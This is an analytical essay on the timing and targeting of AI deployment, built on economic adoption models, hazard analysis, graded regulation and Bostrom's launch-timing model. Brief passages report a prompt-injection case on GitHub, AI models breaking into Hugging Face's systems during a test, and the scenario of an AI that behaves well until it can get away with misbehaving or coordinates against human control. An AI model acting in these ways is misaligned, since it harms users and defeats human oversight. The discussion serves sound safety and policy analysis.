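In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster would cause damage of between one and five times a sector's output, and that half of the sectors using the technology couldn't switch back. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new one improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

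There are two reasons to deploy a better technology more slowly. First, a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth also means faster-growing harm. Second, when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so starting a few years late gives up only a small share of them, while getting stuck with a harmful technology could do a great deal of damage.

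According to Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, adoption should start earlier when a technology improves faster, but later fall behind. If the technology improves by 2.6% a year, no sector should switch to it for about 18 years. If it improves by 3.8%, the first sectors should switch after about nine years, but the most dangerous sectors have to wait so long that overall adoption falls behind the 2.6% case after about 22 years. Rapid progress is therefore a reason to start earlier where a disaster would do least harm and to wait longer where it would do most. This fits targeted caution better than a uniform slowdown, though only if a regulator knows which sectors are more dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman also work out rules for individual sectors on the assumption that the regulator does.

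The result reverses in sectors where the harm from a disaster would be less than the technology's output. There, faster growth is a reason for more adoption. But if the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it is large makes the best delay longer, even when the average damage is small.

The figures of 40 and 60 years, which are not forecasts, depend heavily on the assumption that the new technology begins no better than the old one, so that no sector gains by switching at first. If it began 50% better and then improved by 2.6% a year, with everything else unchanged, about 12% of sectors should switch immediately and all of them within about 29 years. Acemoglu and Lensman describe the uncertainty about such parameters as huge, and point out that faster adoption could be best if regulation could prevent misuse.

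Their most important assumption for the choice between waiting and deploying is that people would learn of any harms just as soon if nobody used the technology. They argue that people can gradually recognise many potential misuses without widespread adoption. This is plausible for some harms. But if a harm appears only when millions of people rely on a system, years without problems among a few users are little evidence of safety. The probability should then stay near 20%, and society will have learned almost nothing from the delay.

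### When only use teaches

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces this assumption with its opposite. A planner chooses what share of possible AI use, *x*, to allow in the first of two periods. Each unit of use brings a benefit *b* per period and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage *d*. If AI is harmful, the probability that the planner finds out by the end of the first period is equal to *x*. Full use is therefore certain to reveal the harm, and no use reveals nothing. When no harm appears, the planner's probability that AI is harmful falls from μ to

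$$\tilde{\mu}=\frac{\mu(1-x)}{\mu(1-x)+(1-\mu)}$$

Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, the prior probability of harm is 20%, and the planner values the second period at 0.9 of the first. A period of full use is then worth 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2 on average.

If the planner can reverse adoption, full use is best. It brings 0.2 in the first period and reveals whether AI is harmful. There is an 80% chance that it isn't, in which case the planner continues and collects a benefit of 1. Otherwise the planner stops. The total is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.92. Allowing no use in the first period reveals nothing and brings only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

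The information can even justify a first period that loses money on average. Full use pays as long as *b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b* is positive, where δ is the weight on the second period. Rearranged, the condition is

$$\mu\le\frac{(1+\delta)\,b}{d+\delta b}$$

With these numbers the limit is 1.9 / 4.9, or about 39%, compared with 25% if there were nothing to learn. Gans's January 2024 draft has *d* − δ*b* in the denominator, which would put the limit at 61%. That looks like a sign error, because at a prior of 50%, which is below that limit, the draft's own payoffs give full use a value of 1 − 2 + 0.45 = −0.55. Correcting it narrows the range in which a pessimist should go ahead, but the main argument still holds. In the abstract of the journal version, Gans (2025) still concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption can be reversed.

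Irreversible adoption changes the sum. If the planner discovers harm, the use already allowed continues, and the discovery only prevents further expansion. With the same numbers, the total value is

$$V(x)=0.18+0.74x-0.54x^2$$

This value peaks at 0.43 when *x* is about 69%, compared with 0.38 for full use and 0.18 for none. More use raises the chance of finding out, but it leaves the planner less to hold back.

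The table shows the best level of first-period use for different priors. The figures come directly from the payoffs, because some of the draft's other formulas also seem to contain slips. In the irreversible case, for example, the draft gives 33% as the prior at which all use should stop, but the payoffs imply about 28.6%.

| Prior probability of harm | Nothing to learn | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
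|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a prior of 20%, a planner who can't reverse adoption should allow less than if there were nothing to learn. At 27%, the same planner should allow more, because some use is the only way to discover that AI is safe.

Gans also considers "lab learning", in which researchers can discover the harm without any public use. At the 20% prior, holding everything back for one period is worth 0.18 plus 0.54 times the laboratory's chance of catching a real harm. If adoption is irreversible, waiting is better than the best partial rollout when that chance exceeds about 47%. If adoption is reversible, waiting is worth less than full use (0.72 against 0.92) even if the laboratory is certain to catch a real harm, because one bad period does limited damage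 and the planner prefers to have the benefits in the meantime.

"Reversible" here means that people can stop using the technology, not that they can undo what has already happened. Learning by doing is therefore a poor fit for the developer's 50-unit harm, even if the developer could withdraw the model the next day. The dangerous version causes that harm only 4% of the time, so a release without incident lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 50% to 49%. If each release carried the same independent risk, the developer would need 54 harmless ones to bring that chance below 10%. A single clean result from a test that catches half of dangerous models would lower it from 50% to 33%. Wide use is a good way to discover frequent, small harms, but a long run without accidents is weak evidence about rare, enormous ones.

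### Small trials

A developer can try a system on a small scale instead of waiting or releasing it fully. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models this choice for a company that buys AI while the best available models keep improving. Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI. In the paper's illustrative numbers, deploying now costs 2 units and earns money at once, but ties the company to a system that may capture only part of later progress. Waiting is free and lets the company decide after seeing the next models. A pilot costs 0.12 units and earns nothing immediately, but teaches the company how to use AI well.

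A pilot is better than waiting exactly when it costs less than the expected improvement in the later decision, discounted for time. If the company expects the best models to become 1.8 times as capable, and a system installed today would capture a fifth of that progress, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and full deployment −0.098. If the system would capture four-fifths, full deployment is worth 0.358 and there is no reason to run a pilot. If the company expects the models to become only 1.4 times as capable, the pilot loses 0.103, which is worse than doing nothing.

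In this model, greater uncertainty about future AI models raises the value of both waiting and piloting, but doesn't change the value of deploying immediately. So a company can respond to uncertainty by running a pilot instead of only waiting. Tewari advises testing things that will still matter when the AI model changes, such as which exceptions need human judgement. Tewari also advises deciding beforehand which result would lead to deployment and which would end the project, because even an impressive demonstration has almost no value if it doesn't affect a later decision.

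Tewari's model is less helpful for judging danger to the public, because the company in it can lose no more on a pilot than the pilot's price. The harm from a small trial of an AI system that could help someone start an epidemic has no such limit. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, include harm to society. They propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a sandbox (a controlled trial), then use the trial's results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. They argue that a tax on the harm wouldn't achieve the same result, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each of them expects. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, also prefers small experiments to a pause, so that people can identify harms while they can still limit the damage.

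For this to work, a trial has to be more likely to expose harm than its size would suggest. In Gans's formal model, a trial covering 5% of uses has a 5% chance of exposing a real harm. In the irreversible case above, that trial would be worth 0.22, about half as much as the 69% rollout. If close monitoring raised the chance of discovery to 50%, the same trial would be worth 0.45, slightly more than the rollout. Releasing a system to a few customers without close monitoring gives up most of the benefit of deployment while revealing little about whether the system is harmful.

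### Where different AI harms come to light

Gans suggests that laboratory learning works when what is being studied behaves the same way in the laboratory as outside it. Regulators already rely on this kind of learning for drugs, medical treatments and building materials. Some dangers of AI can also be studied this way because they depend mainly on what a model can do. An evaluator doesn't need to deploy a model widely to find out whether it can break into a test network or give accurate instructions for a dangerous experiment.

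In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, asks Narayanan what should happen if a randomised trial showed that AI could guide ordinary high-school students through making smallpox, including getting around identity checks on DNA orders. Narayanan hopes that regular testing would show the danger approaching, so that governments could respond gradually, and he would rather tighten controls on materials than pause AI. He accepts that some form of pause could be justified if the evidence were compelling and a pause would really keep the capability from attackers. Waiting has a clear purpose in this case, because the developer can learn something from a test before anyone gets hurt.

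Other harms depend on how people change their behaviour, and laboratory tests can easily miss them. Gans's examples include social media algorithms that look innocuous at first but have broader effects after deployment, and AI in schools. Generative AI may make it harder to assess students and so discourage them from working, but over a longer period it could give them new, personalised ways to learn. A short study might record the discouragement and miss the later benefit, so laboratory testing can delay harmless systems as well as pass harmful ones. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, which summarises Gans's work, concludes that for such harms the precautionary argument is "turned on its head", because faster adoption brings both the benefits and the evidence sooner.

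That conclusion is too strong for schools if Acemoglu and Lensman are right that schools may be unable to give up AI once they adopt it. A harm that appears only in use and is hard to reverse belongs in the last column of the table, where the best answer is often partial adoption. School systems could learn more from partial adoption by introducing AI in some schools before others, which would give researchers a comparison group. Letting every school adopt it at once would reveal the harm faster only if someone was measuring what students learned.

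The most difficult harms are those that may give no clear sign before the disaster itself. Cotra worries that companies will use AI almost exclusively to develop more powerful AI, so that its effects on the rest of the world arrive late and suddenly. In that case, years of ordinary customer use could reveal nothing about the danger. Narayanan expects the effects outside AI companies to be gradual, whatever happens inside them. He also argues that letting weaker models spread helps society build an "immune system", while measures that prevent every small failure could leave it unprepared for a large one. Cotra replies that very capable AI systems might coordinate against human control, in which case defences built with the help of other AI systems might fail.

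The immune-system argument assumes that small failures resemble large ones. That is reasonable for fraud and for many cyberattacks, where defenders can practise on weaker versions of the same problem. It is much less reasonable for an AI system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to get away with misbehaving, because its early record would look like evidence of safety. Deploying such a system would therefore mislead people about how safe it is, and so would waiting passively.

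Even laboratory work can reveal a danger too late. Two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test, which exposed a serious danger only after the break-in had happened. When a model can act on its own, testing it is partly learning by doing, and the developer needs to contain the test as carefully as a small public trial.

Cotra and Narayanan agree most closely on the value of evidence from inside AI companies. Cotra would like outsiders to see the companies' own trials of how much AI speeds up their staff, and records of how employees use it and how much authority they give it. Narayanan says that if such records showed companies rapidly handing over broad decisions and large sums of money to AI systems, he would change his mind about much of the debate. He strongly supports collecting this evidence and considers doing so a much lighter intervention than restricting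 open models. Collecting it would let society learn from existing use without releasing a model more widely or holding back the ones people already have.

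## Finding out whether the danger can be isolated

Evidence about a danger is most useful when it shows which part of a system the danger comes from, because the developer can then restrict that part and release the rest. This works only under four conditions. Somebody has to identify the danger before it does harm. The developer has to be able to cut it off without giving up most of the benefits. The restriction has to hold against people who try to get around it. And the permitted uses must not let people rebuild what was restricted, for instance by assembling forbidden instructions from the answers to a series of harmless-looking questions.

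### How much a restriction can leak

In the running example, holding back the function that carries 90% of the expected harm and releasing the rest is worth 1.08 − 0.1 = 0.98. Research has an even chance of later clearing the function for release, which adds 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06, for a total of 1.04. Holding back the whole model until the research is complete is worth 0.6, even if the delay loses no value.

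The two plans differ only when the model is dangerous. Holding then brings 0, while the restricted release still brings 0.88.

So far the restriction has been perfect. If it blocks only a share *e* of the function's harm, the plan is worth

$$V(e)=1.04-0.9\,(1-e)=0.14+0.9e$$

| Share of the function's harm blocked | Value of the restricted release | Compared with holding (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.04 | Better |
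| 75% | 0.82 | Better |
| 51% | 0.60 | Equal |
| 25% | 0.37 | Worse |
| 0% | 0.14 | Worse |

The advantage disappears when the restriction blocks less than about half of the function's harm. A restriction that blocks none of it is worse than a full release (worth 0.2), because legitimate users lose the function while attackers keep it.

Two moderate weaknesses can together make a restriction fail. Suppose a restriction stops 70% of the harm, but people can recreate 30% of what it stops by combining permitted functions. It then blocks only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the harm, and holding the model is slightly better.

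The developer may also have misjudged what the function does. If it accounts for a share *s* of the harm and a share *b* of the benefit, the plan is worth 0.2 − 0.6*b* + *se*. Suppose the restriction works perfectly. If the function turns out to supply half the benefit instead of a tenth, the plan is still worth 0.80. But if it supplies a tenth of the benefit and accounts for only 40% of the harm, the plan is worth 0.54, and holding is better. In this example, misjudging the function's share of the harm matters much more than misjudging its share of the benefit.

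The extra 0.06 depends on very good research. The function adds 0.12 units of benefit, but in a dangerous model it also adds 1.8 units of expected harm, so the developer should add it only if the chance that the model is dangerous is below 0.12 / 1.8, or about 6.7%. A clean result from a test that catches half of dangerous models leaves that chance at 33%, which is low enough to justify releasing the rest of the model but too high to justify adding the function.

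### One rule for every sector, or several

Acemoglu and Lensman, whose model has sectors of the economy switching to a new technology one at a time, also ask how a government could get the timing right. Firms switch too early if nobody intervenes, because a firm that gets stuck with a harmful technology bears only part of the damage. The best remedy is a separate tax on each sector's use of the technology, equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore:

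$$\tau_i=\mu\lambda\eta_i\,\frac{\delta_i-\gamma_i}{\rho-g_N}\,Q_N$$

As before, μ is the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. δ is the total damage and γ is the part that the sector's firms bear, both measured relative to the technology's productivity, *Q*. The discount rate is ρ and the technology's growth rate is *g*. Dividing one year's damage by ρ − *g* gives the present value of damage that continues and grows with the technology.

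To illustrate the gap between private and total damage, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that firms bear the square root of the total. With their other parameter values and growth of 2.6% a year, the tax starts at about 99% of output in a sector where a disaster would do damage worth five times output, and at 21% where the damage would be twice output. The tax rises with growth and falls with each year that passes without a disaster. In the long run it falls to zero only if λ is larger than the growth rate.

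Such taxes require detailed knowledge of every sector. A government without that knowledge might charge everyone the same amount, but a uniform tax delays all firms without changing their order, so those with the least to lose still adopt AI first. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a uniform tax can produce the best outcome only if private and total damage rise together. They may not, since AI-generated disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for social media companies. If firms in the sectors that would do the most damage would themselves suffer least, the best uniform tax amounts to a general ban that ends for everyone at the same time.

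Banning the technology in only the most dangerous sectors can change the order in which sectors adopt it. Sectors below a chosen level of damage may use it freely, and those above that level have to wait until a set date. The two economists call this a regulatory sandbox, although it isn't a controlled trial. They prove that if firms in every sector bear less than the full damage, and the sectors are otherwise alike, some choice of level and date is better than no regulation. Combining the ban with a uniform tax is generally better than using either alone. The regulator still has to identify the dangerous sectors, but can do so with a rough ranking instead of an exact damage figure for each.

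The proof assumes that a barred sector goes without the technology. This is hard to ensure with general-purpose AI, because a school may obey a ban while its students use the same model on their phones. A regulator therefore has to estimate how much of the harm a sector ban would block, just as the developer has to for a single function.

### Tracing a hazard through an AI agent

The economic model takes each sector's damage as given, but somebody has to find out where the danger lies. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis method, can help. It starts with the losses people want to avoid and works backwards to rules that would prevent them. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a calendar agent, an AI system that resolves scheduling conflicts and can list events, change them and send emails. In the paper's example,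 a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. Without any attacker involved, the agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues.

The analysis runs as follows:

1. List the people affected. Here they are the user and the other people invited to events.
2. Write down what each of them values, then turn it into a loss. The user values privacy, so the loss is a leak. Guests value prompt notice, so the loss is a delay.
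3. Ask what the agent could do to cause each loss, such as putting private details in an email.
4. Decide which losses are important enough to prevent, and write a requirement for each.
5. Translate the requirements into rules that software can check. No email may contain information that is private from its recipient, and after every change to an event the agent must immediately email each guest once.
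6. Divide the agent's possible actions into those to block, those to require, those to allow without asking and those that need the user's confirmation.

Doshi and colleagues want separate software to check each action before it happens, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. The agent can still use its email and calendar, but it can't pass private information from one to the other. This restriction is much narrower than a ban on email, and it leaves the agent useful.

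The team tested the idea in a formal model of the agent, using a program that tries every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the program quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent and leave room for useful work, but weaker evidence about a real agent, which would also need someone to label every piece of data correctly as private or public.

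Hazard analysis is especially good at finding dangers that come from combinations. Doshi and colleagues describe a case on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in which planted instructions caused an agent to read private files and then publish them. Programmers need agents for both tasks, and a review of either ability alone could have approved it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that a system can head toward a loss even when every AI in it works exactly as its developers trained it to. A developer who checks permitted functions one at a time will therefore miss some of the ways they can combine to recreate the danger.

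The fuller method in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) also examines the safeguards. For every action, analysts ask whether it could cause harm if it is missing, wrong, badly timed, out of order, too long or cut short. They repeat the analysis after adding a safeguard, because the safeguard can cause problems of its own, such as suppressing correct answers. The method takes a lot of expert labour, so engineers mainly use it where lives are at stake, as in aviation.

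Doshi and colleagues deliberately chose an agent with a narrow job. They think general-purpose agents are hard to secure because it is hard to specify exactly what such an agent must never do. A frontier model has the same problem on a larger scale. A developer could avoid part of this problem by first offering the model through narrow products, each with its own analysis, and opening general access later.

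### Matching scrutiny to risk

A regulator can't carry out a full hazard analysis of everything. Nuclear regulators oversee installations from small research reactors to power plants, and they divide their attention using what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls a "graded approach". This means the strictness of controls should match, as far as practicable, how likely a loss of control is and how bad it would be.

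The IAEA's *Application of a Graded Approach in Regulating Nuclear Installations*, published in 2021, sets out three steps for regulators. They first identify the decision they have to make, such as how often to inspect a plant. They then list the relevant factors and rank them by importance for safety. Finally, they combine the factors, usually through expert judgement, and decide. The factors include a reactor's power, the amount of radioactive material it could release, the quality of its containment and the number of people nearby. Early on, regulators ask whether an accident could do harm only inside the building, elsewhere on the site or beyond it.

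The IAEA accounts for uncertainty with a factor it calls "proven-ness", so an unfamiliar design can deserve closer scrutiny than a familiar one of the same power. Applied to AI, this would mean examining nearly every use of a new frontier model closely at first, because none has a record, and then easing the scrutiny of each use as its record grows. Targeted caution would therefore start close to general caution. The IAEA's location factor also has an AI equivalent, since the same model deserves more scrutiny when it can operate a company's network than when it can only answer questions.

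AI regulators would lack the data that nuclear regulators can use. According to the IAEA's *Applying the graded approach*, a more systematic graded approach needs historical records of the radiation doses that workers and the public have received. Fraud, cyberattacks and loss of control have no common unit of exposure comparable to radiation dose. Nuclear regulators find grading difficult even with a common unit, and most of the IAEA's peer reviews of national regulators have led to recommendations or suggestions about it. A first grading scheme for AI would depend heavily on judgement, so regulators should write down their criteria before applying them, as the IAEA advises.

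### Protection against failures nobody listed

Hazard analysis and grading both begin with dangers that people can name. The philosopher of technology Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, describes four engineering practices that can also help against the rest:

- **Inherently safe design** removes a hazard instead of enclosing it. Builders use fireproof materials, for example, instead of flammable ones that they have to keep cool.
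- **Safety factors** make a structure stronger than its expected load requires.
- **Negative feedback** shuts a system down when a device fails or its operator loses control. A train stops if its driver falls asleep and lets go of the dead man's handle.
- **Independent barriers** stand one behind another, so that a later one still works if an earlier one fails.

Hansson says engineers expect safety factors to cover five problems: heavier loads than expected, weaker materials, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Statistics can help with loads and materials but much less with the other three, which are mostly mistakes in the engineer's understanding, because a calculation can't easily correct for the possibility that it is wrong.

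Hansson argues for independent barriers with the example of a supposedly unsinkable ship. A risk analysis gives it such a small chance of sinking that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life they could be expected to save. He thinks a good engineer should install them anyway. The *Titanic* could stay afloat with four of its sixteen compartments flooded, so its owners provided lifeboats for only about half the people on board, and about 1,500 died.

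The argument is reasonable. Suppose the analysis puts the chance of sinking at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the true figure is one in a hundred. The overall chance is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the analysis's figure. An engineer who maximises expected value can accept this and include the possibility of error in the calculation. But Hansson doesn't say when to stop adding barriers. Any set of barriers could fail for an unknown reason, so the argument always supports adding one more, and the engineer still has to weigh the cost.

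*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) lists 24 principles, including both procedural and technical safeguards. Many don't require a slowdown or a precise target. For instance, a developer who leaves dangerous material out of a model's training data doesn't have to foresee every trick someone might have used to extract it.

Barriers are harder to apply to AI because they need to fail independently. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, explains that nuclear engineers calculate very low accident probabilities by assuming that their barriers work on different physical principles. Replacing physical devices with software undermines that assumption. AI safeguards are also software, and two AI monitors with similar training may miss the same attacks.

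Whether two guards fail independently can change the developer's decision. Suppose each guard blocks 40% of the dangerous function's harm. If they fail independently, together they block 64%, and the restricted release is worth 0.72, which is better than holding the model. If they always miss the same attacks, together they block only 40%, so the release is worth 0.50 and holding the model is better.

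### What a safety margin for AI would measure

A safety factor compares strength with load. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy of the deployed model. This suggests that, for AI, the load might be what the model can do, and the strength what its safeguards can contain.

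For some dangers, a developer can calculate a usable safety factor. Suppose skilled attackers need 200 hours to get past a safeguard, and the developer needs 20 hours to notice them and cut them off. The safety factor is 10, but it applies only to that kind of attack. Engineers also use a separate factor for each way a structure can fail, such as bending or metal fatigue, and a wide margin against one may offer no protection against another.

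An AI system's margin can also shrink while the safeguard stays the same, because attackers share new tricks and users connect the model to better tools. If the time needed to get past the safeguard halves every six months, a tenfold margin would be gone in about 20 months. Halving the pace of that change would make the margin last about 40 months and give the developer more time to measure it again. This supports slowing frontier development as a whole when capabilities are outgrowing many kinds of safeguards, but only if people use the time to strengthen them.

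Making a component stronger doesn't always make the system safer. In Leveson's example, a tank built to withstand more pressure can create new dangers of an explosion or a chemical reaction if it ruptures. Similarly, an AI monitor with access to everything an agent sees may catch more misbehaviour, but it also gives attackers another way to reach the data.

### Whether a deployed model can stop safely

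Negative feedback works only if the system has a safe state to return to. Leveson points out that a nuclear plant can rely on shutting down as its main protection, while an aircraft in flight can't always rely on shutting down its systems.

Even a cautious-looking response can be dangerous. Leveson describes a chemical reactor in England whose computer was programmed to sound an alarm and leave all its controls unchanged if anything went wrong. One day it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. A catalyst had just entered the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. It sounded the alarm and kept the flow low, as programmed, and the reactor overheated and released its contents into the air. No part had failed, but leaving the controls unchanged was the wrong response at that moment.

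A chatbot that runs on its developer's own computers is at first more like the nuclear plant. The developer can switch it off, and most users will only be inconvenienced. It becomes more like the aircraft once hospitals or power companies depend on it and have given up their older systems. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, the developer can't shut it down, because copies will keep running on other people's computers.

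Agents can be hard to stop safely even when few people depend on them. If a calendar agent stops after moving a meeting but before emailing the guests, they will turn up at the wrong time. Stopping halfway through a bank transfer or a change to a hospital's records could do much more damage. Designers therefore need to specify what an agent should finish, undo or hand over to a person before it stops.

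The lack of a safe state strengthens the case for caution before deployment, when a developer can still hold a model back without disrupting anyone. Developers can restrict only the uses for which no replacement exists, and allow those where customers keep an older system ready to take over. But if many essential services came to depend on one model, an emergency restriction on it could itself cause a disaster.

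### Speed limits as a uniform measure

Speed limits show what a uniform measure can achieve. They slow careful drivers as well as reckless ones, and nobody has to predict which car will crash. Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019), in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, combined studies of changes in speed limits and their enforcement from more than a dozen countries. In one model that fits the data very well, deaths change with average speed *V* according to

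$$\frac{\text{deaths after}}{\text{deaths before}}=\left(\frac{V_{\text{after}}}{V_{\text{before}}}\right)^{5.5}$$

For crashes that cause injuries, the best estimate of the exponent is 3.9. Reducing average speed by 10% would therefore cut deaths by about 44% and injury crashes by about 34%, while making each journey about 11% longer. Raising average speed by 1% would increase deaths by about 5.6%. The WHO's *Road traffic injuries* gives the older rule that 1% more speed raises the risk of a fatal crash by 4%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts deaths and the second counts fatal crashes, which can each kill several people.

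The exact exponent is uncertain. Elvik and colleagues had only 18 estimates for deaths and 31 for injury crashes. Their preferred figures leave out roads where traffic began at more than about 95 km/h, because including them implied that slowing from 125 to 95 km/h would almost eliminate deaths. A simpler average of all the results for deaths gave an exponent of 4.4. Another model, in which the effect depends on the change in km/h instead of the percentage change, also fits very well. The Global Road Safety Facility's *Speed Management Tool*, which uses that model, warns that the research comes from high-income countries. These uncertainties cast little doubt on the main result, that small reductions in speed prevent a large share of deaths.

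Speed limits work so well because higher speed makes nearly every kind of crash more likely and more severe. AI has no single factor like this. Slower growth in capabilities would give people more time to prepare for many dangers, but it wouldn't make an existing model less useful to a criminal. Researchers also don't have before-and-after measurements of AI harm under different limits, so any exponent for AI is a guess.

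The running example shows how much depends on that guess. Suppose the developer can't reliably locate the danger and considers releasing the whole model to only some users. If harm rises in direct proportion to the number of users, a smaller release reduces benefit and harm by the same proportion, so no partial release is worth more than the 0.2 from a full one. If harm rises with the number of users to the power of 5.5, as deaths do with speed, releasing to 71% of users is worth 0.70.

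Removing the right function is still better, at 0.98 before any later release. But if the developer removes the wrong function, and it carries only 10% of the harm, the release is worth 0.18. With the 5.5 exponent, the developer would need to be at least 65% sure it had found the right function before choosing to remove it over setting the general limit. If harm rose only with the square of the number of users, the best general limit would be worth 0.36, and 22.5% confidence would be enough.

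## Counting what delay costs

So far the running example has mostly left out the downsides of waiting. To estimate them, the developer has to know whether a delay destroys benefits or only postpones them, which harms continue in the meantime, and whether people will turn to a worse alternative.

### Lost and postponed benefits

Suppose the developer's model would bring its 1.2 units of benefit evenly over two years. If a successor will replace it on a fixed date, a six-month delay loses a quarter of the benefit, or 0.3 units. If the successor also arrives six months later, users still get all 1.2 units, but they get them later, which at a discount rate of 3% a year is a loss of about 0.02 units. Holding back just the dangerous function loses a tenth as much in either case.

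A company that automates its bookkeeping a few months late loses only those months' savings, but a patient who dies before a cure arrives gets nothing from it. People who argue against delay often point out that about 170,000 people die every day. The deaths caused by a year's delay would be those that AI would have prevented during that year, not all 62 million. There could be few of them if new drugs are already queuing for clinical trials.

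Dangers from existing AI also continue during a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares the danger remaining on a laboratory's planned path with the danger of standing still at its current level of capability. An extra month of research makes the rest of the path safer but adds a month of exposure to what the laboratory has already built. If the path ahead carries a 10% chance of disaster and a month of research removes a fiftieth of it, the research lowers that chance by 0.2 percentage points, and the pause is worthwhile unless standing still for the month adds more risk than that. The comparison assumes that the laboratory later resumes the same path at the same pace, but it may not if it has gained computing power while it waited.

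People may also replace a delayed product with a worse one. Suppose half the use of the developer's model would move to a rival's model that does twice as much harm per use. Delaying the model would then produce 0.6 units of benefit and 1.0 of expected harm, which is worse than releasing it. A targeted restriction has the same weakness. If half the use of the dangerous function moved to the rival, the value of the restricted release would fall from 0.98 to 0.14, slightly less than the 0.2 from a full release.

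### Bostrom's model of when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed case against a long delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when people now alive should want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He compares their situation to that of a heart patient who is considering a dangerous operation and will die fairly soon without it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play is safe.

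Bostrom's first model offers only two choices, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400>40,\quad\text{so}\quad x<97\%$$

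The 97% limit depends on how many years superintelligence would add to people's lives. If it added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33%. The limit would also be lower if people cared less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today and 40 are worth about 18, so the limit falls to 44%.

The second model adds the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. People die at a yearly rate of *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1400 after a successful one. The chance of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a rate *r*. If the launch happens after *t* years, life expectancy is

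$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until then by the chance that the launch succeeds and by 1,400 years. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *p*\* is about 19%. At that level, another year of research would remove about two percentage points of risk, but deaths during that year would cause a loss of roughly the same size. Faster research makes it worth waiting for a safer system, so if research halves the risk every year, *p*\* falls to about 3%.

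The table uses results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to show the best delay when safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| How the model values future life | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% yearly discount | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
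| 3% discount, life after launch twice as good | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| As above, with moderate risk aversion | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

These delays are shorter than many supporters of a pause would want, but some are very long by the standards of an AI company. In this table, someone who puts the initial risk at 50% should wait between 6.7 and 11.3 years. The delay is usually short when safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

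The discount rate also matters most when safety research is slow. If safety work removes only 1% of a 50% risk each year, the model's optimal choice is to launch at once when every year counts equally, and to wait 29 years at a 3% discount rate. If safety work removes none of the risk, discounting changes the optimal choice from launching at once to never launching. Discounting usually lengthens the delay because it reduces the value of the extra centuries of life after a launch. It can shorten the delay if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people want the improvement sooner.

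The best delay also depends on age. With an initial risk of 50% and risk falling by 10% a year, the formula gives a best delay of about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. He argues that the best delay is shorter if a policy gives extra weight to whoever is worst off.

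### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In his later models, Bostrom separates the time it takes to build the system from any pause between building and deploying it. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system, because they can test it directly and use it in their work.

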